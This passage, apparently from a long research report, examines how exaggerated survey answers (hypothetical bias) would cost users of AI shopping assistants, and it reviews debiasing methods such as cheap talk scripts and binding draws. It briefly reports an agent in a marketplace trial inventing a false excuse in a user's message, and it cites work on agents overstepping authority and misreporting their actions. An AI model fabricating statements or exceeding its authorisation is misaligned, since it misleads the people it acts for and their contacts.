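Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, cite a survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound (about 16%) for Fair Trade coffee. They then ran experiments in 26 American grocery stores. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of an uninformative one. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%, while sales of the more expensive coffee held fairly steady after an 8% price increase.

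The survey and the store figures cover different people, so they can't be used to calculate a bias ratio. They do suggest that many shoppers care about Fair Trade but that some won't pay much for it. Suppose three users tell their assistants that they would pay a dollar more for Fair Trade coffee, but all three usually buy the ordinary kind.

| Why the user gave that answer | What the assistant should do |
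|---|---|
| To look good, to others or to themselves | Buy the ordinary coffee |
| They had never considered what Fair Trade was worth to them | Explain what the label guarantees and let them decide, perhaps after trying it |
| They mean it, but grab the usual packet when in a hurry | Buy Fair Trade, up to a limit they set |

The second user has no settled preference for the assistant to discover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes conversations in which an AI model helps people work out what they want, on the grounds that preferences in new situations often form through reflection.

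Telling the first user from the third is harder, because neither has bought the Fair Trade coffee. If a user picks Fair Trade when the prices are equal, they care about it at least a little. If they later regret buying the ordinary kind, or choose Fair Trade when they have time to look, they probably hold the ideal sincerely. A shopper who reads the label, thinks about the extra dollar and puts the packet back has made a considered trade-off, and an assistant should respect it.

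### A plan to exercise

In *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018), new gym members planned to go three times a week. They went about twice in the first week and once a week by the end of the second month.

Someone who says "I'll go to the gym three times a week" is stating both a forecast and a goal, and an assistant should treat the two differently. An assistant choosing a membership needs the forecast, and the person's behaviour is a better guide to that than their statement. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied members of three American health clubs who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month. They went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 a visit, when a 10-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. These members were spending their own money, yet their choice of contract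 seems to have rested on a mistaken forecast, as a survey answer can.

When the assistant decides whether to suggest a Tuesday class, the goal matters more. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found that 1,248 gym members overestimated how often they would go. But the members also put an average value of $1.78 on each extra visit they could get themselves to make in the future, so their wish to exercise more was partly sincere.

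People can accept a costly commitment by mistake, so a developer shouldn't treat acceptance as proof that someone wants to be held to a plan. Carrera and colleagues offered gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer had no financial upside, yet 49% took it. But when the researchers offered $80 on condition that people went *less* often, 27% to 34% accepted, depending on the limit. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. An assistant therefore shouldn't impose penalties on its user because they once agreed to some.

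### A fault the buyer can't see

Suppose a user is selling a car with worn brakes. They said in the questionnaire that they would tell a buyer about such a fault, but old emails show that they hid one when selling their last car. Measured against actual behaviour, the usual benchmark, the profile is biased towards honesty, and "correcting" it would produce an assistant that hides the fault. The shock experiment raises the same problem, since people gave up much less real money to spare a stranger pain than others said they would.

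Whatever the user truly prefers, the benchmark is wrong here because the buyer bears the danger and never agreed to the user's standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might refuse a request to harm others directly, and the refusal would apply even if the user had been dishonest in both the questionnaire and the sale.

The objection is that people hire agents to take their side, and in almost any bargain the other party gives something up. An assistant that volunteered its user's highest price would be useless in a negotiation. But the law and ordinary morality already distinguish driving a hard bargain over a sound car from hiding a danger. The coffee case is even less like hiding a danger, because a user who declines to pay extra for a farmer's benefit isn't deceiving anybody.

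### Letting the user choose the standard

A developer could ask users which standard to apply in each area. Someone might want the assistant to rely on their past purchases when choosing appliances, follow their stated goals when choosing food, and ask them about donations.

Asking users which standard they want is also a hypothetical question. A user may pick "hold me to my ideals" for the same flattering reasons they claimed those ideals. People also misjudge how well an assistant will represent them, as many of Ellis and Huang's participants did when they chose between the two assistants. That is evidence of poor forecasting, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to want an assistant that follows their ideals. If the developer sets a default standard, many users will probably keep it without thinking, as employees do with retirement plans.

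A question is less hypothetical when something depends on the answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people an incentive to report which general rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them where their choices broke their own rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. An assistant could do something similar before placing a real order that the user will pay for. It could say, "You said you prefer Fair Trade, but you bought the ordinary coffee the last six times. Fair Trade costs a dollar more today. Which would you like?"

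Users could also judge the results later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes assessing an AI system partly by whether the person, looking back, still endorses what happened. But the assistant may have influenced the person in the meantime. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate could carry out someone's stated objective while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. A user whose assistant has bought ordinary coffee for two years may approve of every order because they no longer think about Fair Trade.

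Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments advise people only when several measures of their interests agree, and otherwise not intervene. An assistant responsible for restocking a user's coffee has to do something when the tin is empty. If the user doesn't reply to its question, it can buy one small packet of the usual kind and ask again before setting up a regular order.

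## What does an inflated profile cost its owner?

A small overstatement in a profile costs the user little, but a large one can cost more than the assistant is worth. Under simple assumptions about prices, a profile that states twice what the user would really pay cancels the gain from letting an assistant shop. These losses are measured against the user's real willingness to pay, which isn't the right benchmark for every decision, as the Fair Trade and smoking examples showed.

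### The cost of one wrong number

Suppose an assistant buys a feature whenever its price is no higher than its value in the user's profile, and pays the shop's price. The feature is worth v to the user, but its value in the profile is kv, where k is the bias ratio. The price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to P, where P is at least kv. The user's surplus from a purchase is v minus the price.

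1. With the correct value, the assistant buys whenever the price is below v. This happens in v/P of cases, and the user gains v/2 on average each time. The expected surplus per offer is v²/(2P).
2. With an inflated value, the assistant also buys at prices between v and kv. This happens in (k − 1)v/P of cases, and the user overpays by (k − 1)v/2 on average each time.
3. Multiplying the two terms in step 2 gives the cost of the error, (k − 1)²v²/(2P).
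4. The user is left with

Net surplus per offer = [1 − (k − 1)²] · v²/(2P)

The cost rises with the square of the error because a larger error leads to more bad purchases and makes the average one worse.

*Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research* (Lusk, Alexander and Rousu, 2004) gives an equivalent formula for someone who states the wrong maximum price in a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery. An assistant with a price limit is in much the same position, except that shops set the prices.

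For the quiet dishwasher, let the real value of quietness be $60 and let surcharges range from $0 to $200:

| Bias ratio (k) | Assistant pays up to | Average gain per offer | Share of surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $30 | $6.75 | 25% |
| 0.7 | $42 | $8.19 | 9% |
| 1 | $60 | $9.00 | 0% |
| 1.35 | $81 | $7.90 | 12% |
| 2 | $120 | $0.00 | 100% |
| 3 | $180 | −$27.00 | 400% |

All these losses are calculated, and nobody has measured them in assistants. The ratios 1.35 and 0.7 come from experiments described earlier and are only illustrations. At k = 3, the user loses, compared with having no assistant, three times the surplus that a correct assistant would have earned.

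The formula also covers understatement, which is less risky than overstatement. A profile that states half the real value loses its owner a quarter of the surplus, while one that states double the real value loses all of it. Understatement can never lose more than the whole surplus, because at worst it stops the assistant from buying.

"Without an assistant" here means the user never buys the feature. A user who instead checked every offer and judged each one correctly would earn the full $9 but spend time doing it. At k = 1.35 the assistant's errors cost $1.10 per offer, so the assistant is still worth having if checking an offer takes more than $1.10 of the user's time.

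*The Confidence Game* (2026) applies the same measure to a different error, AI agents misstating their confidence. It expresses a user's loss as a percentage of the gain from an honest agent, so a user who loses more than 100% would be better off with no agent at all. In its model, users who take the agents' stated confidence at face value lose more than 100% when fewer than 64% of agents are capable of the task.

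### Overstatements and understatements don't cancel out

A profile has many entries, and some may be too high while others are too low. If the entries have similar real values and face similar prices, the formula gives:

Average share of surplus lost = (average k − 1)² + variance of k

Suppose half the entries have a bias ratio of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The average ratio is 1, so the profile looks unbiased, but the user still loses 25% of the surplus. With an average ratio of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 37%, about three times the loss if every entry had a ratio of 1.35.

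Most of the loss comes from extreme entries. If prices range high enough, a single entry with k = 5 cancels the gains from 15 correct ones. This matters because the experiments on willingness to pay found many modest ratios and a few very large ones.

### Other price patterns

An inflated profile costs its owner money only when a price falls between the real value and the profile value. In the original dishwasher example, the $90 surcharge lies between the real value of $60 and the profile value of $120, so the user loses $30. At a surcharge of $50 or $130, the assistant makes the right decision despite the error, and the user loses nothing.

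The highest surcharge on the market also limits how much the user loses. If no surcharge exceeds $100, an assistant with a limit of $120 already accepts every offer, so raising the limit to $180 leaves the user's loss at 44% of the surplus.

Lusk and colleagues calculated the cost of a $2 error under several price patterns, all between $0 and $10. With evenly spread prices, the error cost $0.20 whether the item was worth $2, $5 or $8 to the buyer. That is 100%, 16% and 6% of the buyer's surplus, so the same error in dollars matters most for features the user values little. When prices clustered around the item's real value to the buyer, the error cost 70–80% more. Clustered prices may be closer to ordinary shopping, since sellers try to set prices near what buyers will pay.

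An inflated profile can cost its owner even more in an auction. Lusk and colleagues calculated that in a Vickrey auction with ten bidders, someone who bids $10 for an item worth $8 to them loses $1.11 on average. An assistant that bids for its user needs an accurate profile most when the user is likely to win.

People also seem to take more care when mistakes cost them more. In an experiment, Lusk and colleagues assigned values to 20 students, so they knew what each student should have bid. Students with high values missed the right bid by over 2.5 times as much in the lottery as in the auction, where mistakes cost more. By the formula above, a user who overstates by 10% loses only 1% of the surplus, and so has little reason to work out the exact number for a questionnaire.

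### When does inflation change the ranking?

An assistant that has to buy coffee only chooses which packet to get. Suppose that a Fair Trade coffee costs the same as an ordinary one, and that its origin makes it worth $2 more to the user while its taste makes it worth $3 less.

| Profile | Origin | Taste | Fair Trade minus ordinary | Assistant buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +$2 | −$3 | −$1 | Ordinary |
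| Both doubled | +$4 | −$6 | −$2 | Ordinary |
| Only origin doubled | +$4 | −$3 | +$1 | Fair Trade |

Doubling both weights leaves the choice unchanged, but doubling only the weight on origin reverses it, and the user ends up with a coffee worth $1 less to them. The assistant buys the wrong packet if the bias ratio for origin is more than 1.5 times the ratio for taste. When prices are equal, only uneven inflation can misrank the options.

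When prices differ, even uniform inflation can change the ranking, because the prices aren't inflated too. Suppose the Fair Trade coffee tasted the same but cost $3 more. An assistant with a correct profile, which values Fair Trade at $2, would reject it. Doubling every weight would raise that value to $4, and the assistant would buy it.

For larger sets of options, the loss is the real net value of the best option minus that of the option the assistant buys. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, describes a general method for a similar problem, in which the features of what people buy differ from what they expected when they chose.

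The coffee weights are invented, but researchers have observed uneven inflation. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2011) attribute it to self-image in *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods*, the working paper on the wildlife campaign and restaurant vouchers described earlier. They also argue that, even when the money was real, people valued the campaign more in the experiment than they would outside it. If so, a profile checked against laboratory payments could still favour ethical features too strongly.

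The more features a profile covers, the more chances there are for uneven errors. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI copies of people search for matches among an unlimited number of other copies. When enough characteristics matter, even small errors in the copies lead to worse matches than people would find by meeting just two others in person. The result is theoretical and concerns matches between people, but an assistant choosing among thousands of apartments faces a similar risk. The highest-scoring apartment may rank first because it has the features the profile exaggerates most.

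### Sellers who learn the inflated value

The formula assumes that shops set prices without knowing the profile. If a seller learns the profile value and charges that amount, the user loses (k − 1)v on every purchase. For a feature worth $60, that is $21 at k = 1.35 and $60 at k = 2. The user then loses money at any ratio above 1, rather than only above 2 as with evenly spread prices. An understated profile then benefits the user if the seller still agrees to sell, since a user whose profile says $42 pays $18 less than the feature is worth to them.

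A seller may be able to work out a user's willingness to pay from how the assistant shops. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, buy headphones from another copy of the model in 720 simulated conversations. In half of them, the buyer had a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no dollar figure. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular willingness to pay, from $50 to $500. A third copy then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

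Across the six descriptions, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of intended value. They rose by only $0.21 when the buyer instead had a numerical budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Removing details such as the user's occupation from the transcripts barely helped, because the buyer's questions still suggested what it would pay.

The customers were invented, and the sellers didn't use the estimates to set prices. But Alavi and Nozari's result suggests that a seller would learn the value implied by the profile. If the profile makes a user who would pay $100 sound like an audiophile, the seller would estimate what an audiophile would pay.

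An inflated profile can make the user overpay even if the agent has to reserve part of the estimated value for them. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models buying agents that accept a price only if it leaves the user a set share of that value. With a share of 20% and a correct estimate of $60, the agent pays up to $48, so the user gains at least $12. If an inflated profile puts the value at $120, the same rule allows a price of $96, which is $36 more than the item is worth to the user.

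Xie cites an estimate by Dubé and Misra (2023) that personalised prices raise a firm's profit by 19% and reduce consumers' total surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers pay less than before. A user with an inflated profile could miss out on one of those lower prices.

### Permissions

A profile can also overstate what a user is willing to share. A user can lose only so much money on an unwanted dishwasher, and the shop may take it back, but once an assistant has shared a medical record with a company, nobody can undo that.

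In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) compared hypothetical and real decisions by the same people. In 2022, Hungarian respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to give researchers their social media data in imagined studies. Nine months later, 769 of them received a real request. Their average rating had been 5.1, and 62% consented, but only 21% handed over their data. The correlation between rating and donation was 0.28, so the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated.

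Part of that gap came from effort, since 41% of the sample consented but never finished the process, which involved downloading and uploading large files. An assistant could do this in seconds, removing an obstacle that had given people time to reconsider. A casual "yes" in a questionnaire that an assistant acts on could therefore have more serious consequences than the same answer in a survey.

Users may also grant more access than a task needs. In the permission scenarios studied by Wu and colleagues, 97% of participants agreed at least once to share unnecessary data. They were most careless with items that sounded harmless, agreeing to share the name of their online workspace in 89% of the cases where the task didn't require it. These decisions were imagined, but an assistant that learned from them would overshare real data.

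*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond what they had authorised, even if they rated the finished task a success.

### Gifts and messages

If a profile exaggerates a user's generosity, the assistant may send a $100 wedding present when the user would have chosen one for $40. The user loses more than the extra $60, because the recipient may feel obliged to reciprocate and the user can hardly explain that the gift was a mistake. This example is an inference from the generosity experiments; no study cited here has measured the losses from such gifts.

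An agent's messages can misrepresent a user even when the profile is accurate. In Anthropic's office marketplace, one employee's agent arranged a day out with a colleague's dog and explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. The model had made up the move. The employees enjoyed the outing, but a similar invention in a message to a landlord could cause trouble.

Recipients may also think less of the sender if they learn that an AI helped write a message. *Social Media Clones* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people trusted the writers of emails less after learning this. Any use of an assistant risks this loss of trust, and an exaggerated message would presumably add to it.

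### Small errors, repeated

An error of a few cents per item is easy to miss, but it adds up when the assistant repeats it. Suppose a user would really pay $1 extra for organic food, the profile lists $1.35, and surcharges range from $0 to $2. The error then costs about 3 cents per item considered, by the formula. If the assistant considers 100 such items a week, that comes to about $159 a year.

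Users may not notice what an inflated profile costs them. In two of the marketplace's four runs, Anthropic randomly gave some employees a weaker AI model as their agent. Across all the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the deals of both models as almost equally fair. The weaker model got worse prices because it bargained poorly, but a user who overpays because of an inflated profile has no better way to tell.

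Larger errors aren't necessarily easier to spot. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure, such as overstepping authority or misreporting what was done. Participants thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show how many failures people actually miss.

Errors shared by many users can also affect market prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI buyers' mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Hypothetical bias doesn't average out to zero when most users overstate the same feature. If millions of assistants overvalued quiet dishwashers, manufacturers could charge more for them, and even people who shop for themselves would pay the higher price. But Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Dai and Koh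 (2024) in which some distortions in AI buyers' choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

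## Which ways of asking bring answers closer to real choices?

The most reliable way to bring answers closer to real choices is to tell respondents beforehand that one of their answers will be picked at random, and that they will then pay for and receive what they chose. Where that is impossible, warning respondents about hypothetical bias lowers the amounts they state by about a fifth on average, but it can also push accurate answers too low. There is less evidence for other changes to the questions.

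Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of methods for reducing the bias in choice experiments. In about half of them, nobody made a real choice, so the researchers could see whether a method changed the answers but not whether it made them more accurate. If a warning lowers the amount someone says they would pay from $60 to $50, the new answer is more accurate if they would really pay $45, but less accurate if they would really pay $60. If a warning doesn't change the answers, it may have failed, or there may have been no bias to remove.

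The table lists the methods that researchers use before or during the answer. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What the respondent sees | Cause it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk script | A warning that people often overstate what they would pay | Budget neglect |
| Consequentiality script | A statement that somebody will act on the answers | No incentive |
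| Oath | A promise to tell the truth, often with a signature | No incentive, self-image |
| Reminder | "You can always buy neither" or "Your budget is limited" | Budget neglect |
| Honesty priming | A word puzzle with words such as "sincere" | Self-image |
| Indirect question | "What would other shoppers pay?" | Self-image |
| Bayesian truth serum | An extra question about how others will answer, and a reward | No incentive, strategy, self-image |
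| Binding draw | A notice that one answer will count | No incentive, strategy, budget neglect |

### Cheap talk

Cummings and Taylor introduced the cheap talk script in 1999. Their version describes the bias, explains why it might occur, and sets out what follows from it, with a request to answer as if the situation were real. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga call these three parts introduction, motivations and implications. Most later researchers shortened the script. Only about 10% of the 172 articles that Xhakollari and colleagues examined used all three parts.

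Twelve of these articles tested whether the script worked. Three found that it did, four had mixed results, and five found that it didn't. Neither the script's length nor its number of parts explained the different results.

This count is hard to interpret. According to Xhakollari and colleagues, the three successes compared surveys with and without a script and included no real purchases. Among the five failures, Aoki and Akai (2022) found no hypothetical bias to reduce, and Broadbent (2014) suspected the same in a study of a local trail. Moser and colleagues (2013), who included real purchases of apples, found that the script lowered the values of most features, but the reduction was significant for only one, and some bias remained.

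Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20% on average. It worked better when the bias was larger, which helps explain why single studies disagree. It also worked better for public goods, and when it was combined with a reminder about budgets or substitutes or with other methods. Haghani and colleagues describe experiments in which cheap talk had more effect on people unfamiliar with a product's features, and worked only for those who found the task easy.

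An assistant could easily show a short warning before it asks a question. But most such warnings tell people that they overstate what they would pay, which is the wrong advice for questions about travel time, where people often understate it. A developer would need to know the direction of the bias before writing the warning.

### Does the warning wear off?

A set-up questionnaire might contain dozens of questions, so the effect of a warning at the start has to last through the later ones. Howard, Roe and Nisbet, in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, surveyed 1,209 Ohio residents online about programmes to reduce harmful algae in Lake Erie. One group read and summarised a 322-word cheap talk script, while a control group did a neutral word task. Everyone then ranked the options in five choices, which appeared in random order.

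The control group would pay $5.81 a year for each percentage point by which a programme reduced the harm, and the cheap talk group would pay $2.78. The whole difference came from the weight each group gave to price. The table shows this weight per $100, calculated from Howard and colleagues' estimates. A more negative number means that price mattered more.

| Choice | Control group | Cheap talk group | Significant difference? |
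|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.55 | −1.14 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.49 | −1.08 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.44 | −0.90 | Narrowly not |
| 5 | −0.63 | −0.80 | No |

Howard and colleagues conclude that the effect of cheap talk fades, but their results could also mean that the control group catches up. The gap between the groups shrank by 0.56 from the first choice to the last, and 0.46 of that came from the control group paying more attention to price. The cheap talk group hardly changed. The same thing happened in an earlier experiment on almonds by de-Magistris, Gracia and Nayga (2013), which Howard and colleagues reanalysed. The weight the control group gave to price rose over 16 choices, and the weight the cheap talk group gave it did not fall.

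Practice may therefore have some of the same effect as a warning. Or it may just make choices less random, which would raise every weight and leave willingness to pay unchanged. Carlsson and colleagues (2012), whom Howard and colleagues cite, found less random error when people repeated a set of eight choices. A developer could put a few practice questions first and give them little weight in the profile. But nobody in the Ohio survey paid anything, so it can't show which group's answers were closer to the truth.

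### What the cuts of 41%, 95% and 99% mean

Press coverage of Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis reported that cheap talk reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 41%, consequentiality by 95%, and certainty follow-ups, which researchers use to correct answers afterwards, by 99%. *Environmental Values, Stated Preferences, and Hypothetical Bias* (Penn, 2017) includes an earlier version of the analysis, with the calculations behind these figures.

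Penn estimated how each method changes the logarithm of the bias ratio, so a coefficient of b multiplies the ratio by exp(b). The coefficient for cheap talk is −0.231, and exp(−0.231) is 0.79, which means stated amounts fall by 21%. This is close to the 20% in the later study of cheap talk alone, but only about half of the reported 41%.

The reported percentages appear to be absolute falls in the bias ratio, multiplied by 100, and they fit a starting ratio of about 1.96. Penn obtained them after dropping the most extreme 5% of the comparisons. With every comparison included, the equivalent figure for consequentiality is 137%, which can't be a proportional fall because no ratio can fall by more than 100% of itself. The following table shows what the coefficients imply.

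| Method | Reported cut | Fall in stated amounts | Bias ratio without extremes (starts at 1.96) | Bias ratio with all data (starts at 2.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 41% | 21% | 1.56 | 2.01 |
| Consequentiality | 95% | 48% | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Certainty follow-up | 99% | 50% | 0.98 | 1.34 |

An unbiased ratio would be 1, and 1.96 is almost 1 above that, so the reported figures are close to the share of the gap that each method removed. With all the data included, cheap talk still removes about 41% of the gap, but the other two methods remove only about 80%. A developer who expected a consequentiality script to eliminate the bias would be relying on results that exclude the worst cases.

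Only about nine of Penn's 908 comparisons (1%) tested consequentiality. The analysis also included only studies with real payments, and Penn found in his review of the consequentiality literature that studies of ordinary consequentiality scripts appeared to lack them. The 95% therefore probably comes mostly from experiments in which answers had a real chance of affecting the outcome, so it is weak evidence for a script that merely tells respondents their opinions matter.

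### Telling people that their answers matter

Penn tested such a script himself in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2016. He asked 397 people to make six choices about donating $1, $5 or $10 to plant habitat for monarch butterflies. Participants had first earned $10 in a separate task. In the real-payment group, each person rolled a die after the six choices to determine which one would be binding.

The other three groups made hypothetical choices after reading a consequentiality script, a cheap talk script or no script. The consequentiality script said that policymakers knew about the study and expected to use its results in conservation decisions. The last column below shows what people would pay for public access to the site.

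| Group | People | Choices in which they donated | Value of public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real payment | 159 | 29% | $2.06 |
| No script | 87 | 41% | $1.70 |
| Consequentiality script | 80 | 43% | $6.48 |
| Cheap talk | 71 | 43% | $4.57 |

Neither script brought stated donations closer to real ones, and both moved the stated value of public access further from the real one. The groups were small and Penn compared several features, so chance may explain part of this. Carson and Groves describe a motive to overstate in surveys about voluntary donations, and the consequentiality script may also have given respondents that motive.

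Other results for consequentiality scripts vary. Bulte and colleagues (2005) found that one lowered stated values at least as much as cheap talk did. Kemper, Nayga and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Honesty Oath and Consequentiality in Choice Experiments*, tested an oath and a consequentiality script. According to Penn, the script lowered the value of some features of chicken breast, but about two thirds of its text was the kind of budget reminder usually found in cheap talk. Three unpublished studies that Penn cites found no effect.

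### Reminders, oaths and word puzzles

Reminders are the simplest method. In a survey about feta cheese that Xhakollari and colleagues reproduce, Tran and colleagues (2025) told people that they could always buy none of the products and that their food budget was limited. The best evidence for budget reminders is that they make cheap talk work better. Penn's meta-analysis found no significant effect for a mixed group of less common methods that included budget reminders, but most of those methods had been tested in only one or two studies.

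An assistant could make its reminders more specific than a survey can. It could say that the quiet dishwasher would leave $90 less for everything else this month, rather than just mention a limited budget, and it could offer "neither" as a choice every time. This takes no real effort and the reminder is true for every user, so it is worth doing even though the evidence for it is thin.

Some researchers ask respondents to swear an oath that they will answer truthfully. Howard and colleagues cite three studies, from 2013 and 2014, in which this reduced the bias. Unlike most cheap talk scripts, an oath doesn't push answers in one direction, so it may be less likely to lower an answer that was already right. However, it can't correct a sincere mistake. Many people would also find it odd to swear an oath to a shopping app, and they might tick the box without thinking.

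Researchers use honesty priming to try to influence people without telling them. De-Magistris and colleagues had participants unscramble sentences before choosing almonds in a laboratory. Those whose sentences were about honesty stated lower values than an ordinary hypothetical group, and their values did not differ significantly from those of people making real purchases. Howard and colleagues tried a shorter online version, in which people matched words such as "candid" and "sincere" with synonyms, and found no significant effect on price sensitivity.

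They attribute the difference mainly to the online setting, but their participants also did only 6 word tasks, while the almond shoppers did 24. Either explanation makes priming a poor choice for an assistant. Few users would complete 24 word tasks during setup, and some would resent a hidden attempt to influence them.

### Asking about other people

People have less reason to flatter themselves when the question is about somebody else, so a researcher can ask what other shoppers would pay and use the answer to estimate what the respondent would pay. The drawback for an assistant is that it has to buy for the user, and a user who thinks most people overpay for quiet dishwashers may not care about quiet at all.

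Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) keeps the direct question and adds a prediction. Each person gives their own answer and estimates what share of the others will give each possible answer. They then earn a reward with two parts:

Answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

Prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share · ln(predicted share / actual share)

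The average in the answer score is a geometric mean. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose researchers ask people whether they would pay a dollar more for Fair Trade coffee and what share of respondents will say yes. If 30% say yes and the average prediction was 20%, each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Anyone who predicted 20% also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

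The scoring rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who wants Fair Trade coffee might guess that 30% of others do, while someone who doesn't might guess 17%. Each therefore expects their true answer to be more common than the average prediction, and so earn the higher score. The argument holds only if the group is large and people believe the others are answering honestly.

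*Unraveling hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments*, the grocery study described earlier, found that the truth serum and indirect questions each reduced the bias without removing it. The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, which can be wrong. A user who sincerely expects to pay $120 for a quiet dishwasher, but would refuse to pay $61 in the shop, gets the best expected score by saying $120. A company with many users could run the scoring, but it would have to give them money or credits and explain the rule to most of them.

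### Making one answer binding

Paid conjoint studies, which are choice experiments with real purchases, go further. A respondent might answer ten questions, each offering two priced products and the option of buying neither. At the end, a random draw picks one question, and the respondent buys the product they chose in it at the stated price, or buys nothing if they chose neither.

With n questions and an equal chance for each, the respondent's average payoff is:

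Average payoff = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Each u is the value to the respondent of the option they chose in that question, after paying for it. Since u₁ depends only on the first answer, u₂ only on the second, and so on, the respondent does best by picking the option they prefer every time. This holds even with three options, because there are no other voters whose choices the respondent has to anticipate.

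The researcher must set the questions in advance or choose them without regard to the answers. If an AI assistant instead offered lower prices to users who turned down high ones, a user could refuse a good offer early on to get a better one later. To keep honesty the user's best strategy, the assistant would have to draw the binding question from a set that the user's answers can't change.

Drawing one question at random to be binding also weakens the incentive to answer each one carefully. With ten questions, choosing a coffee worth $1 less than the alternative costs 10 cents on average. Evidence on how large the chance of being binding must be is mixed, as the experiments on binding votes showed. Penn describes two experiments, by Landry and List (2007) and by Barrage and Lee (2010), in which answers with a 50% chance of being binding matched answers that were certain to be binding. Mitani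 and Flores (2014) varied the chance of paying separately from the chance that the good would be provided. People contributed less when payment was more likely and more when provision was more likely. The same draw should therefore always decide both payment and provision, as it does in a paid conjoint study.

Making answers binding requires a real purchase, so the method can't be used for public projects or products that don't exist yet. It is also impractical for apartments and usually too expensive for dishwashers. Making the answers of only one user in a hundred binding would cut the cost, but it would weaken the incentive by the same factor. For many choices about pain or medical treatment, the method would be unethical. Participants in many laboratory studies spend money that the researcher has given them, and even when their answers are binding, they may be more generous with it than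 they would be with their own.

Making one answer binding suits groceries well. An assistant could ask eight questions about coffee and say beforehand that one of the answers, picked at random, will be the user's next order. The user needs coffee anyway and pays with their own money, so the set-up questions become ordinary buying decisions.

### Does an assistant's user already have a reason to be accurate?

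For purchases that can't be part of a draw, a developer could tell users that the assistant will act on their answers. This would be a truthful consequentiality script, and the user, unlike Penn's respondents, would pay for the result. None of the studies cited here tests whether telling users this reduces hypothetical bias. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment comes closest, but it had no group that believed the first answers were hypothetical.

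The wording would probably matter. "If the quiet model costs up to $120 more, I will order it and charge your card" makes the purchase and the payment explicit, whereas "Tell us what you like" mentions neither. The first wording is true only if the assistant will place the order and charge the card without asking again.

### When the average is right and the answers are wrong

Nearly all these tests compare group averages, which can improve while some people's answers get worse. Suppose a quiet dishwasher is worth $60 to every user, but half say $60 and half say $120, for an average of $90. A warning then makes everyone lower their answer by a third. The losses below are calculated with the formula for evenly spread prices from the previous section.

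| | Answer before | Surplus lost | Answer after | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate half | $60 | 0% | $40 | 11% |
| Exaggerating half | $120 | 100% | $80 | 11% |
| Average | $90 | 50% | $60 | 11% |

The average answer is now exactly right, though no individual user's answer is. Users are better off overall, but those who answered accurately are worse off because their assistants turn down dishwashers they would have been glad to buy.

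The result could also be much worse. If the accurate users were so worried about exaggerating that they said $0, and the others ignored the warning, the average would again be $60, but the average loss would double to 100%. Real warnings are unlikely to have such an extreme effect, but some do over-correct. Howard and colleagues cite a study by Morrison and Brown (2009) in which cheap talk pushed answers below real values even on average.

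A developer could check for this by showing the warning to a random half of new users and comparing each user's answers with what they later buy when they see all the prices. If the warning works, it should bring each user's answers closer to their purchases, as well as lowering the average answer.

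## Can answers be corrected after they are given?

A developer can improve a profile after the user fills in the questionnaire. Discounting the answers that people were unsure of often brings group averages close to real payments, although the best cut-off for certainty differs between studies. Dividing everyone's answers by the same factor can also help on average, but it makes the profiles of accurate users worse. The developer needs some of a person's real choices to correct that person's profile.

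### Asking how sure people are

A certainty follow-up has three steps:

1. The researcher asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Would you pay $80 for this health programme?"
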